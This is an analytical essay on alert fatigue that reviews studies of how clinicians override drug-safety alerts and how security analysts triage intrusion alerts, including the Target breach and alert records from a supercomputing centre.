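Override rates have also risen over time in several places. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites an increase for allergy alerts from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013 at two American medical centres, and a steeper one elsewhere, from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006. Fatigue could produce this kind of rise, but so could worse alerts. Allergy records are often wrong, and testing doesn't reliably correct them. In one small study that Légat and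 colleagues describe, 55 patients who had tested negative for penicillin allergy came back within a year, and staff recorded 20 of them as allergic again without proper grounds. Mistaken entries like these can trigger alerts that doctors are right to override.

### More alerts and repeated alerts

To separate fatigue from poor alerts, researchers need to know how individual clinicians respond as their alerts vary. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) attempted this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from a network of community health centres in and around New York. The 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They also received about 1.27 million reminders recommending care such as vaccinations or diabetes tests, usually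 when they opened a patient's record.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones. It predicts lower acceptance among clinicians who have more work, more complicated patients, more alerts per visit or more uninformative alerts. There were over a million alerts, too many to check by hand, so the researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A repeat was the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Repeats made up 26% of the typical clinician's reminders and 32% of the drug alerts. The second explanation was desensitisation, or habituation, which predicts that acceptance of a new alert will peak early and then fall.

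The reminder results are partly consistent with overload. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Both figures are relative reductions, adjusted for the other factors in the model.

If more reminders really cause this drop, adding them eventually reduces the total number a clinician accepts. The number accepted per visit is the number received, n, multiplied by an acceptance rate proportional to 0.7ⁿ, and this product is largest when n is about 2.8. The median clinician was already getting 3.2 reminders per visit, so one more would slightly reduce the number accepted.

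But the reminders may not have caused the drop. The study compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders also differed in other ways, such as how ill their patients were. The effect could even run in the opposite direction. If a clinician dismisses a vaccination reminder and the patient stays unvaccinated, the same reminder may well appear at the next visit, so clinicians who dismiss more reminders would receive more of them and see more repeats. Simple overload also doesn't easily explain why clinicians who got more *drug alerts* per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines.

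Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted about the same share of reminders as the others. This counts somewhat against the idea that clinicians click through reminders because they are short of time, but yearly totals are a crude measure of how rushed they are. A clinician who works two days a week has few visits in a year but may be just as rushed on those days. The study also had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

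The drug alerts provide much weaker evidence about fatigue because clinicians accepted under 1% of them, and the median clinician's acceptance rate was 0.0%. A rate that low has almost no room to fall, so even a strong effect of volume or repetition would be hard to detect. The estimated effect of repeats was slightly larger for drug alerts than for reminders, but it was no longer statistically significant once the model adjusted for other factors. Nurse practitioners did accept more drug alerts than doctors, at 0.9% compared with 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely, or rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology. Neither explanation requires the doctors to be more fatigued.

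Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 58.4% for those who had accepted it the first time. The higher rate could be reflex, or clinicians may have already decided that the two drugs were acceptable for that patient, since a repeat usually gives them no reason to reconsider.

There was no sign of desensitisation. Only six reminders were new enough and common enough to follow over time, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them. That reminder was for flu vaccination in patients over 65, and its acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. But six reminders is a small sample. The clinicians had also used the same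 software for years, so by the time a new reminder appeared, they may already have been used to dismissing the thousands of similar ones before it.

### A reminder that lost its effect

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find that doctors responded less over time. They followed 178 doctors for 36 weeks while the record system alerted them to patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. The response rate began at about 50%, dropped by 2.7% in each two-week period and was still 35% at the end, according to Health Data Management's *Study*. (Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as 2.7% a week, but that would have brought the rate below 20%.) The share of alerts that led a doctor to refer a patient fell further, from about 33% to 9%.

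The response rate for these alerts had plenty of room to fall, unlike the rate for the New York drug alerts, and the doctors saw the same request about the same trial throughout. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives a total of 907 alerts, or only about five per doctor over eight months. If this was fatigue, it set in after very few exposures to this alert, perhaps because the doctors were already tired of alerts in general. They may instead have run out of suitable patients, or learned that most of the patients it flagged weren't eligible. Either would explain why referrals fell faster than responses, since a doctor can still answer an alert after deciding that the patient is unsuitable. The published summaries don't show which explanation is correct.

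Most comparisons between hospitals have found no effect of alert volume on override rates. Van der Sijs found no relationship between the number of alerts a system produced and the share doctors overrode, but warned that there were too few studies to be sure. Ancker and colleagues cite a later study by Bryant and colleagues that also found no correlation. According to Légat and colleagues, doctors in the Bryant study overrode 93% of alerts, which left little room to detect a correlation.

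A comparison between hospitals is also a weak test. One hospital may have few alerts because its pharmacists removed the bad ones, and another because it never installed the rules that catch real problems. The first should have a lower override rate, but the second might not. The New York study avoids some of this problem because all its clinicians used the same software, and it found lower acceptance with more reminders. The evidence is still too thin to say how many alerts are too many, and *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, a paper on hospital pop-ups, states that "Optimal alert volume is unknown."

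### Measuring fatigue itself

All these studies measure how often clinicians accept alerts, which isn't the same as fatigue. Clinicians are right to accept fewer alerts if the alerts are getting worse, and a steady acceptance rate is a problem if they should be accepting more. Ray and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for a sustained fall from baseline in *appropriate* responses. They found almost no working definitions of alert fatigue in earlier reviews.

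They would count a fall only if it is statistically significant, lasts, and remains after allowing for other things that affect how people respond. It has to last because a busy winter could lower the rate for a few months. They also want researchers to check whether such falls occur alongside overload, distrust or desensitisation. They present this as a hypothesis still to be tested.

By that standard, neither the New York study nor the trial-recruitment study measured alert fatigue, since neither established which responses were appropriate. The New York study would also have missed any decline in the early years, because the health centres had used their software since 2003, seven years before the study's records begin. Ideally, a hospital that wants to use the measure would start collecting data on the day it switches the alerts on.

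Ray and colleagues also suggest a rougher clue that needs no baseline. If people override every type of alert at a similarly high rate, they may have stopped distinguishing between them, whereas large differences suggest that they are still making judgements, even if some are wrong. The Riyadh figures are mixed. Doctors overrode 64% of egg-allergy alerts and 49% of those classed as new drug allergies, far below the overall 95%. But duplicate, dose and interaction alerts made up 98% of the total, and their override rates were all between 94% and 98%. Doctors may have been overriding these alerts indiscriminately, or all three types may have been nearly always irrelevant.

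### How long alerts stay open

Viewing times suggest whether a doctor could have read an alert. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) analysed 1.2 million pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of the inpatient pop-ups and 39% of the outpatient ones in under three seconds. The median viewing time was 2.4 seconds for inpatients and 3.6 seconds for outpatients. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a clinician could read about ten words in 2.4 seconds, with no time left to think about them or move the mouse.

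These figures exclude drug-interaction alerts because the researchers couldn't get accurate times for them. Most of the pop-ups were about missing information, billing or forgotten tasks, which a clinician may recognise at a glance. Patient safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the rest. Clinicians may have taken them more seriously, but safety alerts were also rarer and more likely to require typing or a changed order, so some of the extra time was probably spent responding to the alert rather than reading it.

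The Duke records also include a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, which prompted the clinician to explain the reading or choose a response. The median viewing time was 10 seconds in the first two months, fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. Habituation or practice with the form could explain the drop, and the study didn't measure whether the clinicians' responses to high blood pressure got worse.

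Volume can't explain the speed for most of these clinicians. The median clinician saw only 12 of these pop-ups a month and spent less than a minute on them in total. The top 5% of clinicians saw about 169 a month each, which made up 41% of all the pop-ups. A hospital-wide average would hide this difference, and if fatigue comes from volume, the top 5% are the clinicians to study.

Doctors spend more time on alerts they open when they choose than on alerts that interrupt another task. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care doctors opened when they chose. When a doctor didn't go on to open the patient's record, the alert stayed on the screen for a median of 15 seconds. Opening the record is better evidence of checking than time alone, and doctors went straight to it after 55% of alerts that recommended a medicine, but only 28% of those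 that gave information without a recommendation.

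## Whether the overrides were justified

To find out whether doctors were right to override alerts, researchers usually have independent pharmacists or doctors check a sample of the overridden alerts against the patients' records. An override is called appropriate if these reviewers judge that it was right.

Wong, Rehr and colleagues used this method in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (2018) to study overdose alerts in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital, where prescribers overrode 93% of the alerts. A group of clinicians first wrote criteria for each kind of alert, drawing on guidelines and their own experience. A pharmacist and a research assistant then independently judged every override, and a third reviewer settled any disagreements they couldn't resolve. The reviewers found 88.8% of 1,418 overrides appropriate. About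 30% of the overrides involved continuous infusions, and nearly all of those were appropriate because the doses followed the hospital's own guidelines, which set different limits from the software's.

The reviewers have more time than the prescriber did, and the record may show them what happened after the override. If the patient came to no harm, they may judge the override too kindly. They also lack information the prescriber had, such as an unrecorded conversation with the patient.

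### Two large samples

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices' software produced 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in three years, and prescribers accepted 40% of them. That share is high for interaction alerts, probably in part because the hospital network had spent years removing poor ones. A physician and a pharmacist examined 496 overrides and found 338 (68.2%) appropriate.

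The other 158 mostly involved drug pairs with serious known risks. In 45 cases the combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, and in 34 it could cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin. In another 26 it could harm the heart, for example by disturbing its rhythm.

Prescribers didn't always do what they said they would when they made "appropriate" overrides. In 121 of these overrides, the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed monitoring in only 43. Prescribers carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 "appropriate" overrides. If an override counts as justified only when the prescriber follows through, the justified share falls from 68% to 43%. The true figure may be a little higher, since some patients also received care outside the network.

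The sample was also unusual, because Slight and colleagues took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. These prescribers may have been more careless than others, or their patients may have triggered more irrelevant alerts, so it's hard to say which way the sample is biased.

Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, reported a very different result from a large teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium. They counted 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions in two years. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, even though each override required a typed reason and a password. The hospital's pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of these overrides and recommended a change in only 453, or 3.2%.

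Half of the alerts were about patients receiving two blood thinners. The software checked the seven days before and after each new order, so a doctor who stopped one blood thinner and started another a few days later set off the alert. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of these alerts and found only 88 in which the patient was on both drugs. The doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88.

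Part of the gap between 32% and 3% probably comes from differences in the alerts, because the Harvard practices had already removed many that were usually wrong. The reviewers also asked different questions. The Harvard panel used reference databases to rule out whole classes of drug pairs, and a reviewer then checked the charts of the 338 overrides that had passed. The Leuven pharmacists asked whether a particular patient's treatment needed to change.

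In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists at a German university hospital checked 647 alerts, most of them classed as severe. They found 535 correct as general statements about the drugs, but only 105 relevant to the patient. For example, an alert that candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium was correct, but the pharmacists rated it irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. A stricter reviewer might object that potassium can rise later, and want a follow-up test before calling the override appropriate.

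### Differences between types of alert

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. The table gives the range of results for five types of alert, based on the review's study-by-study figures, some of which differ from those in its abstract. The next two columns come from one of those studies, set in intensive care, and the last column is calculated from those two.

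| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, all studies | Intensive care: alerts overridden | Intensive care: overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83–100% | 83.6% | 83.4% | 139 |
| Drug interaction | 0–84% | 91.9% | 82.0% | 165 |
| Dose | 44–89% | 96.8% | 43.9% | 543 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 14–57% | 2.3% | 14.3% | 20 |
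| Kidney function | 12–88% | 97.1% | 87.5% | 121 |

The intensive-care doctors had the lowest share of appropriate overrides on alerts about older patients because they accepted nearly all of those alerts, leaving a few overrides that were mostly mistakes. Per 1,000 alerts, they made about six times as many mistakes on kidney alerts as on alerts about older patients, even though 87.5% of the kidney overrides were appropriate. The last column is only a rough guide because the researchers reviewed selected alerts within each type, including just 41 dose overrides and 21 overrides of alerts about older patients.

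Small samples explain some of the wide ranges. The 0% for drug interactions comes from 15 overrides, all of which the prescribers had marked as "inaccurate warning". Differences in criteria may matter more. Poly and colleagues list the Harvard primary care study and a second study that shares several of its authors, covers the same three years and reports the same 60% override rate for interaction alerts. The two probably drew on many of the same alerts, but the second study found only 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 68.2% in the first.

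Reviewers on the same team usually agreed closely. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement shows that a team's members applied the same rules in the same way, but another team could have chosen different rules. Agreement was lower on the Seoul panel, for which Park and colleagues report a kappa of 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor had responded well.

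Alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys are the clearest case of prescribers overriding warnings that reviewers thought were right. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 such alerts, and reviewers found only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. Prescribers who triggered more than 20 of these alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest had an average override rate of 70%. Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but 20 alerts in three years is not many. Those prescribers may instead have had more patients with long-standing kidney disease whose treatment they had already settled.

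### How often harm follows

If the overrides that reviewers call inappropriate are real mistakes, patients should fare worse after them. Poly and colleagues report that in the intensive-care study in the table, adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones. However, reviewers classed 52 of the 56 events as only possibly caused by the drug. Many of the events were abnormal heart tracings, a warning sign of a dangerous rhythm.

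The evidence from overdose alerts is weaker than the reported percentages suggest. Wong and colleagues report harm after 5.0% of inappropriate overrides and 1.3% of appropriate ones, but the 5.0% is one event among the 20 drugs given after inappropriate overrides. They report p < 0.001 for the difference, which is hard to reconcile with their counts. If the 11 events had been distributed at random among the 811 drugs that patients received, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of at least one occurring among those 20.

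Patients received the drug after 63% of the appropriate overrides but only 13% of the inappropriate ones. Fifteen of the orders looked like data-entry errors, such as an extra zero. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught many of the bad orders later. If so, a low rate of harm can't show that the person who overrode the alert was careful.

Ten of the 11 harmful events followed overrides that reviewers had called appropriate. Very ill patients sometimes need high doses despite the risk, so an appropriate override can still end in harm. In *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, Wong, Amato and Seger (2017) drew on more than 47,000 overridden intensive-care alerts and found only seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after mistaken overrides.

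Intensive care is an unusual setting, so it helps to know how often interactions hurt ordinary hospital patients. At three public hospitals in Australia, pharmacists searched the records of 1,170 patients for interacting drugs. The hospitals' prescribing systems had no interaction alerts, so the results show roughly what happens without them:

- The patients had 15,860 potential interactions, and 70% of admissions had at least one.
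- Pharmacists judged 4,285 of these (27%) clinically relevant, given the dose, the patient's age and illnesses, and so on.
- Reviewers found that 76 interactions, in 11 patients, had probably or certainly caused harm. That is 0.5% of the potential interactions and 0.9% of the patients.

If software had raised an alert for every potential interaction, about one in 209 alerts would have concerned an interaction that did harm. The base rate of faulty orders is 27% if a fault means an interaction the doctor should have considered, but 0.5% if it means one that injured somebody. The 0.5% misses harm that appeared after the patient went home or that nobody recorded. Even so, a doctor who dismissed every such alert would hardly ever see a patient harmed as a result, and would get little feedback suggesting that the habit was dangerous.

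### Whether the alerts help patients

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, that compared care with interaction alerts to similar care without them. The studies included 43,413 patients. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27), but they didn't significantly reduce the adverse interactions they were meant to prevent (0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34). Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference could easily be chance.

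These results don't show that the alerts are useless. The interval for adverse interactions runs from a 44% cut in the odds to a 34% increase. Studying rare harm also takes many patients. If 0.9% of patients suffer harm, as in Australia, and alerts prevented a quarter of it, a simple trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. That is more than all eight studies combined.

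Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies of many kinds of prescribing alert. Prescribing improved in 84% of the studies, and most of the few that measured patient outcomes found a benefit. But most of the studies did not meet the review's quality criteria, and randomised trials, which have a stronger design, found better prescribing less often (8 of 13) than the other studies did (50 of 56). Alerts about doses or laboratory results may also be more useful than interaction alerts.

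Alerts can only help with problems the software detects. At the German hospital, ward pharmacists intervened 244 times while checking patients' medicines, and 158 of those interventions were unrelated to the software.

### Skill or reflex

A high rate of appropriate overrides could mean that doctors are filtering well, recognising useless alerts at a glance and stopping for the few that matter. It could also mean that they dismiss alerts by reflex and are usually right because most alerts are wrong. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a perfect doctor would override most alerts, so careful and reflexive doctors can have very similar override rates.

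Doctors who read alerts and doctors who dismiss them unread can have similar rates of appropriate overrides. In Leuven, reviewers objected to only 3.2% of overrides. If the accepted alerts were no more relevant than the overridden ones, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 97% of the time.

We need the detection rate to separate the two readings, and calculating it requires knowing how many of the *accepted* alerts were right. Most studies don't check this, but we can still calculate an upper limit from their data by assuming that every accepted alert was right. We can then compare that limit with the detection rate for a rubber stamp. If doctors accept alerts without regard to whether they are right, their detection rate is the same as their overall acceptance rate.

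| Alerts | Overrides judged wrong | Detection rate if acceptance is random | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe interactions, Leuven | 3.2% | 12% | 81% |
| Interactions, Harvard primary care | 32% | 40% | 67% |
| Overdoses, intensive care | 11% | 7% | 40% |
| Kidney function, outpatients | 71% | 22% | 28% |

We can't tell from reviewing the Leuven doctors' overrides whether they were a rubber stamp or a fairly good check. The kidney figures are more informative. Even on the most generous assumption, prescribers heeded only 28% of the alerts that reviewers thought they should have, which is barely better than random. We don't know whether they failed to read the alerts or read them and disagreed with the criteria. Except for the overdose alerts, the limits also hold only if the sampled overrides were typical, which is doubtful for the Harvard practices.

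Some of the Leuven data suggest that doctors overrode alerts by reflex. They overrode 92.4% of alerts about combining a factor Xa inhibitor, a type of blood thinner, with another blood thinner, and pharmacists wanted a change in 1.1% of those they reviewed. Doctors overrode the same share of alerts about drugs that speed up the breakdown of another drug, but pharmacists wanted a change in 17.8% of those they reviewed. If doctors were screening alerts well, they should have overridden fewer in the second group. That 17.8% is only 19 cases, though, and doctors overrode alerts about other drug pairs much less often.

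Doctors in Leuven also accepted 79% of the pharmacists' recommendations, after a doctor at the hospital had dismissed the software's warning about the same problem. Perhaps that doctor hadn't considered the alert properly. But the pharmacist had also checked that the problem was real for the patient, which the software couldn't do, and the doctor who received the advice may not have been the one who dismissed the alert.

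Park and colleagues did check accepted alerts, and their results show that the Seoul doctors could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. Of the 21 orders that doctors really changed, 13 had relevant alerts, compared with 15 of the 355 that went ahead. The doctors look like rubber stamps in the computer log, where 7.7% of accepted alerts and 7% of overridden ones were relevant, but most of the orders logged as accepted were later re-entered, so they were really overrides. The 46% detection rate given earlier is probably too high, though, because the study sampled overridden and accepted alerts in nearly equal numbers, while doctors usually override these alerts.

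The speed of an override also doesn't show whether it was justified. In an account published by Prova Education, a researcher describes interviews in which clinicians explained how they decide about drug interactions. Many were surprised by "how much nuance went into their own decision", and the researcher concluded that very fast decisions can draw on a lot of expertise. That may be right, but people asked to explain a quick decision can also give better reasons than the ones they used at the time.

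Chart reviewers can find a reason for an override that the doctor never considered. In the Harvard study, prescribers chose "other" as the reason for 80 overrides and left the text box empty. Reviewers found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them, most often that the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. The record would look the same whether the doctor remembered this and didn't bother to type it or never read the alert.

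## What security analysts report and what alert records show

Closing a security alert is like overriding a drug warning, in that a person lets something continue after software has flagged it. But the doctor wrote the order that triggered the warning, while the analyst is judging what other people did, often on another company's network. Closing alerts is also a large part of the analyst's job, whereas drug warnings interrupt the doctor's work, so we might expect analysts to check more carefully than someone who clicks through a warning in two seconds.

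### From detector to closed alert

Detection software raises an alert when network activity matches one of its rules. Most security operations centres feed these alerts into a central system that combines them with other records. A tier 1 analyst, usually a junior, then closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague.

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with three senior analysts to write down what a tier 1 analyst at a commercial centre in Eindhoven should check. They arrived at four stages:

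- Relevance: how specific and how old the rule is, and whether the centre is supposed to monitor the machine at all.
- Other alerts: whether the same alert has fired before, and what else fired around the same time.
- Context: what the machine is for, what data it exchanged and whether it behaved differently afterwards.
- Attack evidence: what the attack would be, who is behind it and whether it worked.

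Handling an alert takes an estimated average of about ten minutes. Analysts without a set process for handling alerts mostly rely on experience, and may lack the records they need. In interviews for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), an analyst serving government customers said that some network diagrams were classified, so an analyst might never see them. Another had investigated a flood of strange traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool nobody had mentioned.

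Analysts also have reasons to close or escalate alerts that are unrelated to the alerts themselves. Some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close. One engineer said that most analysts at centres serving outside customers are afraid not to raise an alarm, so they report many to be safe.

### What "99% false positives" refers to

The 99% figure in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from one lead analyst's remark, not a measurement: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven centres, five of them in the UK. One survey respondent reported that one in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, while another reported that 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

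An earlier interview study found that analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from benign triggers, where an alert correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly detect an outdated version of Java that a company keeps because its older systems need it. The interviewees attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers, so they could complain about the volume without thinking the software was broken.

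Closing a benign trigger resembles a doctor's override more than closing a false alarm does. A doctor may knowingly prescribe two drugs that interact, and a company that keeps an old version of Java also accepts a known risk. The analyst who closes the Java alert may be right for years, until somebody exploits the weakness.

Interviews are a good way to discover distinctions like this one, the pressures analysts feel and the records they wish they had. They can't establish how often analysts miss attacks, because an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never find out. The survey answers fit this problem, since respondents agreed more about false alarms, which they see when they investigate, than about missed events, which they may never learn of. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often flag events that aren't real, and two disagreed. On whether the tools often miss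 real events, five agreed, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

The sample was also small and not random. Senior staff passed on the invitations, and one organisation had the researchers interview several people together, which may have made them less frank.

### Four years of alerts at one centre

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, obtained 115.6 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering April 2018 to July 2022. A security team of nine monitors its network, which has more than 17,000 active users. The researchers worked out the causes of the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards:

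| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempt | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Benign triggers were the largest group, as the interviewees had suggested. They included tests by security firms the centre had hired, and about 2.5 million notices of logging failures unrelated to attacks.

The share of alerts that indicate a real problem depends on what counts as one, as it did for drug interactions. It is at least 27% if failed attacks count, but only about one in 13,000 if the attack has to succeed. By the second standard, an analyst with perfect judgement would close more than 99.99% of alerts.

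Even that overstates how common successful attacks were, because the 1,114 alerts came from only three successful attacks, one of which produced 1,101. In that attack, an intruder got into a server at 3:42 one morning in November 2021. The first alert came two minutes later, and an analyst cut the server off at 7:11. Noticing one alert could have been enough for the analyst to stop the attack, without judging all 1,101 correctly.

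About a month before the break-in, the same intruder set off five alerts by scanning the network for weaknesses. These alerts looked like the 3.8 million other scanning alerts in the record that came from failed attempts. Ignoring them was sensible given the information available at the time, even though they look like missed warnings in hindsight.

The record doesn't include the analysts' decisions on individual alerts, so it can't be used to calculate a closure rate or a detection rate. It does distinguish some software failures from human ones. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. It found seven through network alerts and learned of the other four from users, other tools or outside parties. Analysts couldn't have caught those four by reading the network alerts more carefully. The 11 don't include any attack that nobody discovered, and the alerts from such an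 attack may be among the unknown quarter.

An automatic system blocked the sources of 45% of the later alerts without involving an analyst, which left about 13,764 alerts a day. At Kersten's figure of ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 287 eight-hour shifts a day, and the team has nine people. The centre must therefore deal with most alerts in bulk or not at all, so it would be misleading to say that a person reviews each one.

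Staffing seems to matter too. In the centre's records of 227 successful attacks over 20 years, more attacks began outside working hours than during them. But staff discovered most of the attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning, and discovered more on Mondays than on any other day.

### How well analysts recognise attacks

Kersten and colleagues tested their four-stage process on ten tier 1 analysts, all interns who had recently joined the Eindhoven centre. Each analyst judged 80 alerts from a pool of 200, of which 22 came from attacks the researchers had planted. Five analysts followed the process and five worked in their usual way. A senior analyst judged 50 of the alerts to provide the correct answers.

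| | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts closed | 333 of 400 (83%) | 353 of 400 (88%) |
| Detection rate (alerts worth escalating) | 39 of 44 (89%) | 29 of 44 (66%) |
| False rejection rate (harmless alerts escalated) | 3 of 56 (5%) | 3 of 56 (5%) |

The two groups closed similar shares of alerts, but the group without the process missed three times as many of the alerts worth escalating. Neither group was rubber-stamping. Their d′ values come to about 2.8 with the process and 2.0 without it, so even the weaker group discriminated between alerts about as well as the Seoul doctors did.

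The process may not explain all of the difference. The first five recruits followed it and the next five didn't, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Individual results also varied a lot. One analyst without the process caught eight of nine alerts worth escalating, and another caught three of eight. Planted attacks produced 11% of the alerts, far more than in ordinary work, so the low-prevalence effect could make everyday detection rates lower. The study didn't measure whether the process slowed analysts down, which matters in a centre with thousands of alerts.

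The analysts' written reasons help explain the misses. Those without the process often closed an alert after checking one thing. One dismissed a connection to a suspected attacker because it contained ten packets of data, below a cut-off of 50. The researchers later learned that this cut-off was meant for an unrelated kind of attack.

Other analysts distrusted a type of alert called JA3, which had usually been wrong before. Some muttered that such alerts were probably false, and two closed a JA3 alert that they should have escalated. An analyst using the process had the same expectation ("JA3 is never interesting for us") but escalated the alert after checking the surrounding alerts for more evidence. The analysts seem to have learned to discount these alerts, and in this case the extra checking overcame that habit.

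Experienced analysts can also reach the right answer without being able to explain it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from their own security operations centre and about five minutes for each. The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In one case, permitted work by software developers had set off the alerts. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why, and some said it just felt normal.

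Analysts who explained a verdict poorly may still have checked the alert well, since they were short of time and some may have recognised a pattern they couldn't describe. But a centre can't tell from a correct verdict alone whether the analyst understood the case. The fastest participant, who finished in 18 of the 30 minutes, was highly confident but didn't look at the detailed fields in the alerts and was among the three weakest performers.

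Moosmann and colleagues scored one case as a false alarm, but according to a footnote it was a true alarm, because the machine involved should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the number of correct verdicts falls from 60 to 54.

### The Target breach

The best-known case of an unheeded security alert is the theft of data from the American retailer Target in late 2013. Thieves took the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers, according to *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff.

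Consumerist's *Senate Report* (2014) quotes the Senate committee staff's finding that Target "failed to respond to multiple automated warnings". Some warned that someone was installing malicious software, and others that the intruders were preparing to take data out. The staff worked from public information. Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014) quotes the committee's more cautious overall charge that Target "possibly failed" to take several opportunities to stop the theft.

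Alahmadi and colleagues give a second-hand account of an alert at Target. The company's security team in Bangalore saw the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The detection software could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Many security operations centres do the same, because they expect false alarms and don't want software to disrupt the business. If this account is right, the failure came at the second human check.

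Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, told the committee that the company was asking hard questions about "the judgments that were made at that time". His wording suggests that somebody may have considered the warnings and decided not to act, rather than never reading them. In earlier testimony, reported in Drug Store News' *Target exec apologizes for security breach in testimony*, he said the Justice Department first told Target about suspicious card activity on 12 December.

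The breach shows that a large company with expensive detection software can receive a correct warning, pass it to a second team and still not act, but not how often this happens. To work that out, we would need to know how many correct warnings Target received, how many it acted on and how many false ones it rightly closed. Even a team that caught 99% of real attacks would have a 63% chance of missing at least one attack in every hundred. The case is also famous because the miss was so costly, whereas alerts that analysts handle correctly don't lead to Senate hearings.

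### Why surveys of alert volume disagree

Companies that sell security software often publish figures on how many alerts analysts receive and how overwhelmed they feel. These figures vary widely, partly because there is no standard way to count an alert. All of the following are reasonable daily averages for the Illinois centre:

- 134,738 for April 2018 to August 2020
- 24,965 for December 2020 to July 2022
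- 13,764 for the later period, after automatic blocking
- about 86,000 for the later period, if each scanning alert that the software had merged counts separately for every machine scanned

Respondents' workplaces also differ widely in alert volume. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 45% received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large companies received over 100,000. Two surveys could therefore report very different averages just because they reached different people. The share of "false" alerts also depends on the definition. In Illinois, it could be 49% if "false" covers only known benign triggers, or more than 99.99% if it covers everything except successful attacks.

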